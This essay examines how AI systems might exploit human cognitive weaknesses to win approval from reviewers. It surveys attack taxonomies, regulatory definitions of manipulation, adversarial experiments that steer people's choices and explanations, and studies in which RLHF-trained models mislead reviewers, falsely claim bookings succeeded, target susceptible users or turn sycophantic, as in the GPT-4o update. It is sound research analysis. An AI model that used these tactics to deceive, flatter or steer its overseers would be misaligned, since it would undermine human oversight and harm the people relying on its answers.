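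Security researcher Matthew Canham started a much broader list, the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, which covers attacks on people, animals and AI systems. It had over 350 entries by August 2024, according to Security BSides Las Vegas' *Hacking Things That Think* (2024). The taxonomy separates a vulnerability, such as the need to return favours, from the exploit that acts on it and the technique that carries out the exploit. Users can link these to map an attack. In a fake text message from a bank, for example, the threat of a locked account exploits people's dislike of losses.

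Each entry in the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy has a maturity level, from "theoretical" to "well-established". The upper levels depend mostly on whether criminals use a technique, which helps someone defending a company but gives little idea of how often the technique works. Entries have a field for conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect, but none for effect size or countermeasures. Some entries have weak support. For example, the taxonomy's *All pages* lists ordinary anchoring next to an "anchor" technique from neuro-linguistic programming, a self-help method with little experimental evidence.

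The GAMBiT project started from five biases and tried to use them against people who break into computer networks. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 61 skilled participants spent two days trying to steal data from a simulated company. For 41 of them, the network contained planted items, each meant to trigger a bias. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes accounts whose names wrongly suggested administrator powers, meant to trigger base-rate neglect, and folders of files with memorable names but no use to an attacker. To trigger loss aversion, a file of notes offered a faster route in with a higher risk of detection.

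Participants who met these items got less far into the network (p = 0.0495, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if the items had no effect). They also set off more security alerts, and a smaller share of their commands went towards machines on the real route to the data (p = 0.003). However, the groups took part months apart, so they may have differed in other ways. Many of the items would also waste an unbiased attacker's time, since it is sensible to open a file that seems to contain passwords. The experiment is therefore better evidence that decoys work than that the five biases explain why. It did test the biases on skilled people doing a long, realistic task, and a catalogue for reviewers would need the same kind of test.

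### How laws and companies define harmful manipulation

Official lists describe what AI systems may not do, or which abilities developers must watch for. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be an aim or an effect, although the word "purposefully" leaves the role of intent open to argument. "Vulnerability" here means belonging to a group that needs protection, so the second ban wouldn't cover an expert reviewer who is merely tired and short of time.

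The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers of the most advanced models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Those who follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The drafters were especially concerned about long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Someone who decides whether to release a powerful model might count as a high-stakes decision-maker, but a rater paid to compare chatbot answers probably wouldn't. The code also covers deception under a different risk, loss of control. Companies are still working out how to apply these definitions.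 At their third meeting, signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory" in March 2026.

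The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) published the following month places manipulation under misuse, which means people using a model to harm others. A model that misled its own reviewers would count as misalignment, which Google handles under separate levels. For misuse, Google also requires itself to show that its deployment safeguards are adequate only before it releases a model outside the company, which happens after the training and internal testing where many reviewers work.

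OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had included it among four tracked risks. The company left persuasion to its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. Persuasion is hard to fit into a framework built on thresholds because no particular shift in opinion marks the point where it becomes dangerous. A measured false-approval rate would give a company a more definite quantity to limit, at least for its own reviewers.

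### Objections and replies

A list of human weaknesses can help people who want to exploit them. Deceptive Design describes how the technology industry seized on popular books about cognitive biases, and how one company, Convertize, offers a library of biases as ideas for marketing tests without mentioning any harm to customers. Once a test shows that a design makes more money, a business will probably adopt it, whether or not customers understand what they are agreeing to. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy acknowledges the objection to publishing such "dark knowledge", but argues that people intent on harm will learn these methods anyway and that publishing them might help the public anticipate them.

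The reply is convincing for anchoring or fake scarcity, which have been in textbooks for decades. It is much weaker for a new finding that gives the exact wording of a message, the people it works on and how often it succeeds. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish once the company has fixed it. Human vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a software update, but an organisation can change its review procedure. Researchers could tell affected organisations first, then publish a general description with the countermeasure and keep the most effective messages private.

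AI models could also learn from the catalogue, since developers train them on text from the web. Models have presumably learned Cialdini's principles and the psychology behind them, so much of this harm has already happened. Records of which messages made which reviewers approve wrong answers would be more dangerous, because a developer could train a persuader on them directly. Researchers can restrict access to such records and mark them with canary strings, distinctive text that lets developers filter test material out of training data. The EU code mentions respecting these marks as part of sound testing, but they work only if every developer chooses to look for them. Detectors carry a related risk, because a model trained to avoid setting one off may learn to use the same technique in a form the detector misses.

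Entries also go out of date. Irving and Askell thought that knowledge about judges would outlast any particular training method, because "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This is probably right about the basic effects, some of which have replicated over several decades. But reviewers' habits change as they get used to AI, and the style of AI output changes too. A warning sign based on one model's wording may be useless for the next. Some entries apply only to certain people. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, for example, describes a device that drives teenagers away with a high-pitched noise that most older adults can't hear. Entries for reviewers would need to record the date, the people tested and the AI system involved.

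Official lists need revision too. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Google has revised its framework more often. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, but criticises the latest for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. Being able to revise a list quickly also lets a company quickly remove inconvenient entries.

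The most basic objection is that a catalogue covers only the vulnerabilities that someone has found. Canham's taxonomy describes itself as "non-exhaustive" in Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *CATv.2.0*, a draft of its next version. If known vulnerabilities account for a share c of false approvals, and countermeasures prevent a share e of those, then false approvals fall by

c × e

With c at 60% and e at 50%, they fall by 30%. That would be a worthwhile gain against a system whose mistakes happen to look convincing. The gain could shrink against a system that learns from reviewers' decisions, because training would favour whatever still convinced them.

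Defenders of a catalogue can reply that an organisation doesn't need to name a weakness to notice it. If testers regularly mix outputs they know to be wrong into a reviewer's work, they can detect a problem from a rise in false approvals, even when nobody can explain it, and add the unexplained cases to the catalogue. This only works for errors the testers can produce and recognise themselves. Whether a catalogue could keep up would then depend on how quickly an AI system can find weaknesses that people haven't listed.

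## Whether a machine can find vulnerabilities no one has listed

In a few laboratory tasks, programs have learned to steer people without being given any information about psychology. Testing on people is slow, so most of these programs searched for strategies that worked on a model of human behaviour, and researchers then tested those strategies on new people.

### Two buttons and fifty rewards

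*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) uses a game from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). A player chooses 100 times between two buttons. Each choice brings up either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a program decides whether each button will pay. Its goal is to make the player choose one button, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each button over the game, so it can't reward only the target. A player who pressed at random would choose the target half the time.

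The experiment had three steps:

1. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played the game earlier. Given a player's choices and rewards so far, the network predicts how likely each button is to come next.
2. They stopped training the network and used it as a stand-in for a player. A second program, the adversary, played against it many times and scored a point whenever the network chose the target. By trial and error it learned which placements of rewards scored best.
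3. They ran the adversary on 157 new people. The network tracked each person's real choices, and the adversary used its state to place the next rewards.

The new players chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the stand-in. About three-quarters of the adversary's advantage over an even split therefore carried over to real people.

Timing produced this result, because a player only sees a reward on the button she presses. The number of rewards she can expect to find on a button is

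rewards found = sum of p over the trials on which that button pays

where p is the chance that she presses the button on that trial. As an illustration, suppose the target pays when she has an 80% chance of pressing it, and the other button pays when she has a 10% chance of pressing that. She will find about 20 of the 25 rewards on the target and only two or three of the 25 on the other. If she presses the target 70 times, it seems to pay 29% of the time and the other button 8%.

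In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target button several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary used up the other button's rewards on trials when the player wasn't pressing it. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often if the player strayed. Some simulated players tried the other button once, got no reward and went straight back to the target. The adversary then assigned a reward to the other button on the next trial, just after they had left it.

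Players who preferred the target were responding reasonably to what they had seen. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, also chose the target 73.4% of the time against an adversary trained on it. But Q-learning chose the target only 55.2% of the time against the adversary trained on human data, and the model of human players chose it 58.1% of the time against the adversary trained on Q-learning. The search had therefore found a schedule that worked on people in particular. This counts as a vulnerability in the sense used here because the same method could make either button look better.

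### Attention and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also tried the method on a test of self-control. Participants press the space bar when they see a common signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare signal appears in 35 of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only where those 35 fell, without information about how each person was responding. The researchers fitted the stand-in to data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

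The adversary put more of the rare signals towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. It still spread them out, because people would have stayed alert through a cluster. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but the adversary achieved it by changing only the order of the signals. A reviewer who approves a long series of harmless actions has a similar task.

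The third experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. The stand-in was built from data on 232 people who had received random repayments.

One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it usually repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random, but a fairly crude selfish strategy might have done so too, because a random trustee gives back half of what it receives on average. Another version, which 155 people faced, tried to equalize the two players' earnings and reduced the gap between them. If the investor sent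 10 units, for example, the adversary returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each player with roughly 20.

Average effects don't show whether a program could pick out easy targets. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed reward schedules of this kind in a two-button task and a self-control task. They report that about 36% of people resisted, and that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how susceptible they were (r = −0.60). In anchoring, by contrast, one response is a poor predictor of the next. But some of the correlation may be an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting value, people who start low have further to rise. A slope of −1 would then appear even if starting and final values were unrelated. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86.

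### Images made to fool machines

Adversarial changes that make a classifier mislabel an image also have a slight effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two nearly identical versions of a photograph, one of which had been altered so that classifiers would be more likely to label it, say, a cat. Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing which version looked more like a cat. The limit on how much any pixel could change ranged from 2 to 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

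In one experiment, 389 people saw photographs that did show the animal or object in question, and they chose the version that classifiers favoured about 4 percentage points more often than chance. In two others, with 396 and 389 people, the photographs showed something else, and participants chose the favoured version about 6 points more often than chance. One of these two used a control picture with the same pattern of changes flipped from left to right, so the presence of a disturbance alone can't explain its result. Larger changes to the pictures had larger effects.

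An effect of 4 to 6 points is much smaller than the effect on classifiers, which often give a different label. The question also made the effect easier to find, since both versions showed the same thing and neither answer was wrong. In a separate experiment, 38 people named briefly shown pictures with changes of up to 32 levels. Their error rate was 4 to 9 points higher than when the same pattern was added upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size might simply have hidden useful parts of the picture.

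Researchers disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people could often guess how a classifier would label strange images, but Dujmović and colleagues replied that the agreement was weak and depended on which images the experimenters chose. The images were visibly odd, so participants could reason about what another viewer might say. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by changing images more subtly. They think people and classifiers are both sensitive to certain statistical patterns in natural images, but that people normally give far more weight to the obvious content.

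Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, puts the conclusion more strongly, saying that adversarial examples transfer "from image models to the human brain". The data support this if it means that the changes bias close choices, but they don't show that someone can make a person see a truck in an ordinary photograph of a bear. The researchers optimised the images against classifiers, not people's responses, so a search aimed at people might find images with stronger effects.

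### Explanations altered to steer a decision

A 2024 experiment is closer to oversight, because the participants were judging an AI system's recommendations. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin gave people four tasks: deciding whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and gave an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case, such as education or working hours, had contributed to the recommendation.

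Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then used gradient descent to adjust the scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They didn't change the recommendation, and they required the total of the scores to still support it. Many sets of scores can meet this requirement. For example, scores of +0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 have the same total as three scores of +0.1, but give a very different impression of the case.

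In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to produce similar unfairness in the other tasks. They tested it on 65 to 92 new people per task and measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positives, such as low earners whom participants took for high earners, and in false negatives. Participants made significantly less fair decisions in three of the eight comparisons, one each for income, reoffending and biased text. The result for toxicity was borderline.

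Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings support a slightly weaker claim, because participants might have noticed more if they had compared two explanations of the same case or had a reason to suspect tampering. Li and Yin also used the method to help people reject bad recommendations and accept good ones, which improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

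Participants could not check the scores against the AI system itself, so the experiment shows what can happen when reviewers have to take an explanation on trust. It also needed data from only 80 people, and a company that records its reviewers' decisions would soon have far more.

### New techniques or familiar ones

These programs found techniques that nobody had described to them, but the techniques may already have been known. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that their adversaries may exploit general forms of known biases, and leave the connection to future research. Most of the tactics are clearly related to a known bias.

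| What the search arrived at | Closest known idea |
|---|---|
| Pay for the other button only when the player is unlikely to press it | The "hot stove effect": people avoid an option after bad experiences, so they never learn that it has improved |
| Pay for the target only now and then once the player has settled on it | Occasional rewards can sustain a habit, as animal experiments showed in the 1930s |
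| Put the rare signals late in a long task | Attention declines during long periods of watching |
| Repay generously, then keep everything | Con artists build trust with small sums before taking a large one |
| Change the emphasis among reasons for a recommendation | Framing |
| Change thousands of pixels very slightly | No close match among the classic biases |

The pixel changes are the best candidate for a technique that people would not have thought of, and their effect on choices was small. The tactics that influenced people most are easy to recognise once explained. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the pixel changes were aimed at machines.

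A better comparison comes from an international competition that used the same two-button game. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and assigned each to one of the submitted programs. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program that produced the strongest preference for the target button. The researchers designed it by hand, based on the idea that people like regular patterns. The target button rewarded every second press at first, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other button, the pattern stopped and resumed only after the player had gone back to the target for a while.

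Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as Dezfouli and colleagues' players did. Both studies recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but at different times, so a small difference between the programs could have gone unnoticed. The machine search did about as well as the best human idea in the competition without needing it, but did not find anything that clearly worked better.

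The human designers may have found the less familiar weakness. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say there had been little direct evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, though they admit that their players might have liked the feeling of control or disliked uncertainty. The players lost little. They collected about 25 rewards on average, which is what random pressing would earn, while those with the most even choices collected 28.

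The competition's organisers, however, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that the most successful approach was to design rewards using a mathematical model of choice. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) presents this as a victory over psychological intuition. The competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and for programs that reacted to each player. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won with a program that reacted, so the best approach may depend on whether the designer can respond to the player.

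Automated methods can also discover how people learn without looking for a way to exploit it. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025) used a program that searches for equations, and found that people update their expectations of reward nonlinearly, whereas traditional models assume linear updates. A regularity like this would make a stand-in for human players more accurate, though it isn't itself a vulnerability.

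### From buttons to conversation

The two-button game was easy for the adversary even though there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each button over 100 trials. After every press, the adversary learned whether its last move had worked. People's behaviour in the game is also simple enough for a tiny model to predict. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, the networks that stood in for people in the three tasks had between 3 and 10 units. In conversation, a persuader may send a dozen messages before anyone measures whether the listener has changed her mind, and then it is hard to tell which message mattered.

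Recent work on persuasion tries to solve this with simulated listeners. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader by reinforcement learning, rewarding it after every turn according to how far the simulated listener's beliefs have shifted. The listeners resist for different reasons, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. The persuader improved more than one rewarded only for the final outcome. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), the listeners are also language models, and they mostly changed their beliefs in line with the information they received. These results show that a program can learn to persuade a simulated listener, but whether the same messages would persuade people depends on how accurate the simulation is.

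An adversary that plans several moves ahead needs a stand-in for a person that behaves realistically by itself, and a model that predicts single choices accurately may not do so. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted a person's next choice well from her earlier ones, but when it ran by itself as a simulated participant, its behaviour differed systematically from human behaviour. The paper illustrates how this can happen with a game in which the better of two options changes partway through. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat her last choice will be right on nearly every trial, but if it plays the game alone it may never switch.

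A search can also latch on to a stand-in's mistakes. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) found that a program trained to exploit a model of human players in a cooperative game adapted less well to real players, who were more varied. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true effects of possible messages have a standard deviation of s, the model's errors have a standard deviation of e, and both follow unrelated bell curves centred on zero. For the message that looks best, the share of its predicted effect that is real is on average

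s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 2 percentage points and e is 4, the share is 20%. Out of 10,000 messages, the one the model ranks highest would have a predicted effect of about 17 points and a real effect of about 3.4. A perfect model would have found a message with a real effect of nearly 8 points. Searching with a poor model can therefore still find a message that works, but its effect will be much smaller than predicted.

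As a remedy, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the tactics on people, adding the results to the data, refitting the model and searching again. They expect this to work in many cases but did not try it. For tactics used in conversation, each round would need many people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated changes of belief with a human sample of 84, in which persuaders could send up to ten messages. If such changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average from 84 people is uncertain by about 5 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a badly wrong simulation, but not to choose between two good persuaders.

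Researchers would need a fair comparison to show that messages found by search persuade people better than known techniques do in open conversation. They could give a second persuader a catalogue of known techniques and as many practice conversations as the search used, with the same limits on length and speed. If the messages found by search were still more persuasive, the researchers could rewrite them, keeping their length, confidence and repetition but changing everything else. If a message worked just as well after the rewrite, those familiar features would probably explain its success.

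The test would have to be large. If reviewers accepted 30% of false claims with the rival persuader and 35% with the searched messages, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person made one decision.

Routine review of an AI system's work resembles the button game more than an open conversation does. A reviewer may approve or reject hundreds of an agent's actions in a week, and each decision gives immediate feedback. The agent may also influence the order in which the reviewer sees the actions and the explanations that come with them. Training on human approval already rewards a model for outputs that people accept, so such feedback can arise without a developer deliberately searching for weaknesses.

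## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead

RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answer that people approve. People approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, so the model usually improves. But they also approve some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, and training can make those more common too.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's answers are 50% correct, 10% wrong but plausible and 40% wrong and clumsy. Reviewers approve 80% of the correct answers, 60% of the plausible errors and 20% of the clumsy ones. In a simplified round of training, each kind of answer grows or shrinks according to how often reviewers approve it:

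new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate

The average approval rate is 54% at first, so the correct share becomes 50% × 0.8 / 0.54, or 74%.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Wrong but plausible | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 40% | 15% | 4% |
| False-approval rate | 28% | 37% | 48% |
| Approved errors per 100 answers | 14 | 10 | 7 |

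Two rounds halve the number of errors that get past the reviewers, so most users would be better off. But the remaining errors are harder to catch, because the share that are plausible rises from a fifth to more than two-thirds. This matters most where a single approved error could do serious damage.

The false-approval rate in this example doesn't depend on how many answers are correct. If the questions were so hard that the model never got one right, the rate would still rise from 28% to 48%, with no offsetting gain in accuracy. The outcome would be worse if reviewers approved 90% of the plausible errors, more than the 80% of correct answers they approve, because plausible errors would become more common relative to correct answers in every round and outnumber them after 14 rounds.

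The example leaves out much of what happens in real training. It only changes how often the model gives each of its existing answers, whereas real training can also produce answers the model hardly ever gave before and carry a habit from one topic to another. In real training, a reward model stands in for the reviewers and makes its own mistakes. Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which slows the process. Reviewers may also learn to recognise a recurring error.

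### The early demonstration

Wen and colleagues tested human reviewers on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

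| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

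The paper's abstract gives its main results, the increases in false approvals, as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases. Reviewers' overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 points, depending on the setup, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of reviewers making more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the setup. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were correct, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less.

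In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than for human approval. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with reviewers' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The reward was a reasonable imitation of how these students checked programs, but by choosing it, the researchers had in effect chosen the weakness that the model would learn to exploit.

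### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the training code and reran part of the experiment. For the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, training could reward little except a convincing argument. This is close to the version of the worked example in which the model never gets a question right.

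Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains much of why Wen and colleagues' model didn't improve.

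Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test on human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have found the 28% of answers that were still wrong more convincing than the errors the model made before training. In the first round of the worked example, accuracy rises almost as much as in the new run, from 50% to 74%, and the false-approval rate rises too. The new run is good evidence that RLHF with enough information makes a model more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors become harder to catch.

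The original researchers defended the setup as realistic in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second argument isn't entirely convincing, because the human reviewers in the original experiment had the passage and could at least search it for a quotation. A commenter on the critique also objected that the original paper had presented its training as standard practice, and that other researchers had cited it on that basis.

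The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result comes from only ten reviewers, and the test on their error rates barely reached significance (p = 0.049).

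### Learning whom to mislead

The critics don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped lead a study of a riskier signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small safety-trained model on such ratings, which came from other language models playing the users.

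In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told of it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

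Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the users in the second setting respond this way, while the others gave better ratings to sound advice. Each conversation included background on the user, which suggested, for example, that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. It still did so when the background didn't describe them as gullible. The model learned this without being told to look for susceptible users, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings.

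A model like this is hard to catch by testing it on ordinary users. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include no susceptible users, and a standard test may not include any. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

The usual remedies helped less than expected. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

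No real person took part in this study, so it does not measure how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. It does show that a model can learn to single out a small group if some people reward harmful behaviour and the conversation contains clues to who they are. Paid raters usually meet only the first of these conditions, because the model has no information about them and can learn only what works on raters in general. A reviewer who works with the same agent every day could meet both if the agent can read the reviewer's past comments.

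Some of the models also wrote out reasoning before they replied, and this reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or bad for them. It is the most thoroughly studied behavior that training on human approval might teach a model. It led to a public failure in April 2025.

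On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

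OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early account of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

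The checks before release failed too. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to justify releasing it. A trial that measures how much people like a model can't show whether it pleases them too much. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

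### How much of it comes from approval

Raters have a fairly weak preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three collections of human choices between AI outputs. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers and the source of Wen and colleagues' general reward model. It was only 1.5 points in the third collection, whose raters came from five countries.

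Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer should agree with them when they are. When users are wrong, the preference depends on who is rating. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in the third collection slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

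A weak preference can still have a large effect if training pushes hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(β × r)

and then rescales. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time, which in the usual model of such choices gives it a reward about 0.2 higher. With β at 10, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of e², or 7.4. A model that used to agree with 20% of users' mistakes would then agree with 65% of them.

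The same formula makes agreement rarer when corrections earn the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user had made a mistake and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers they chose from, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and the less often it did on the rest.

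The results of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) fit that mixed picture. The study measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Most of the sycophancy was present once the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

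These findings weaken the common claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out that ratings contribute to it. Developers, including OpenAI, often take example answers from existing models, so a new model could pick up a habit that an earlier one learned from ratings. The three models were also small and learned from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models have more chance to discover what pleases people when they generate new answers and have them scored, as in Wen and colleagues' study and the GPT-4o update.

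### Newer models and remedies

Developers now measure sycophancy and train against it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports results from Anthropic's own automated audit, which scores each model's sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10 (most) over roughly 4,000 investigations. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

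Those scores are low, but the audit measures unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology. A model could score well on it and still defend a wrong answer persuasively to a reviewer who has expressed no opinion. Measuring that would require a study like Wen and colleagues', with a recent model, human reviewers and full information during training.

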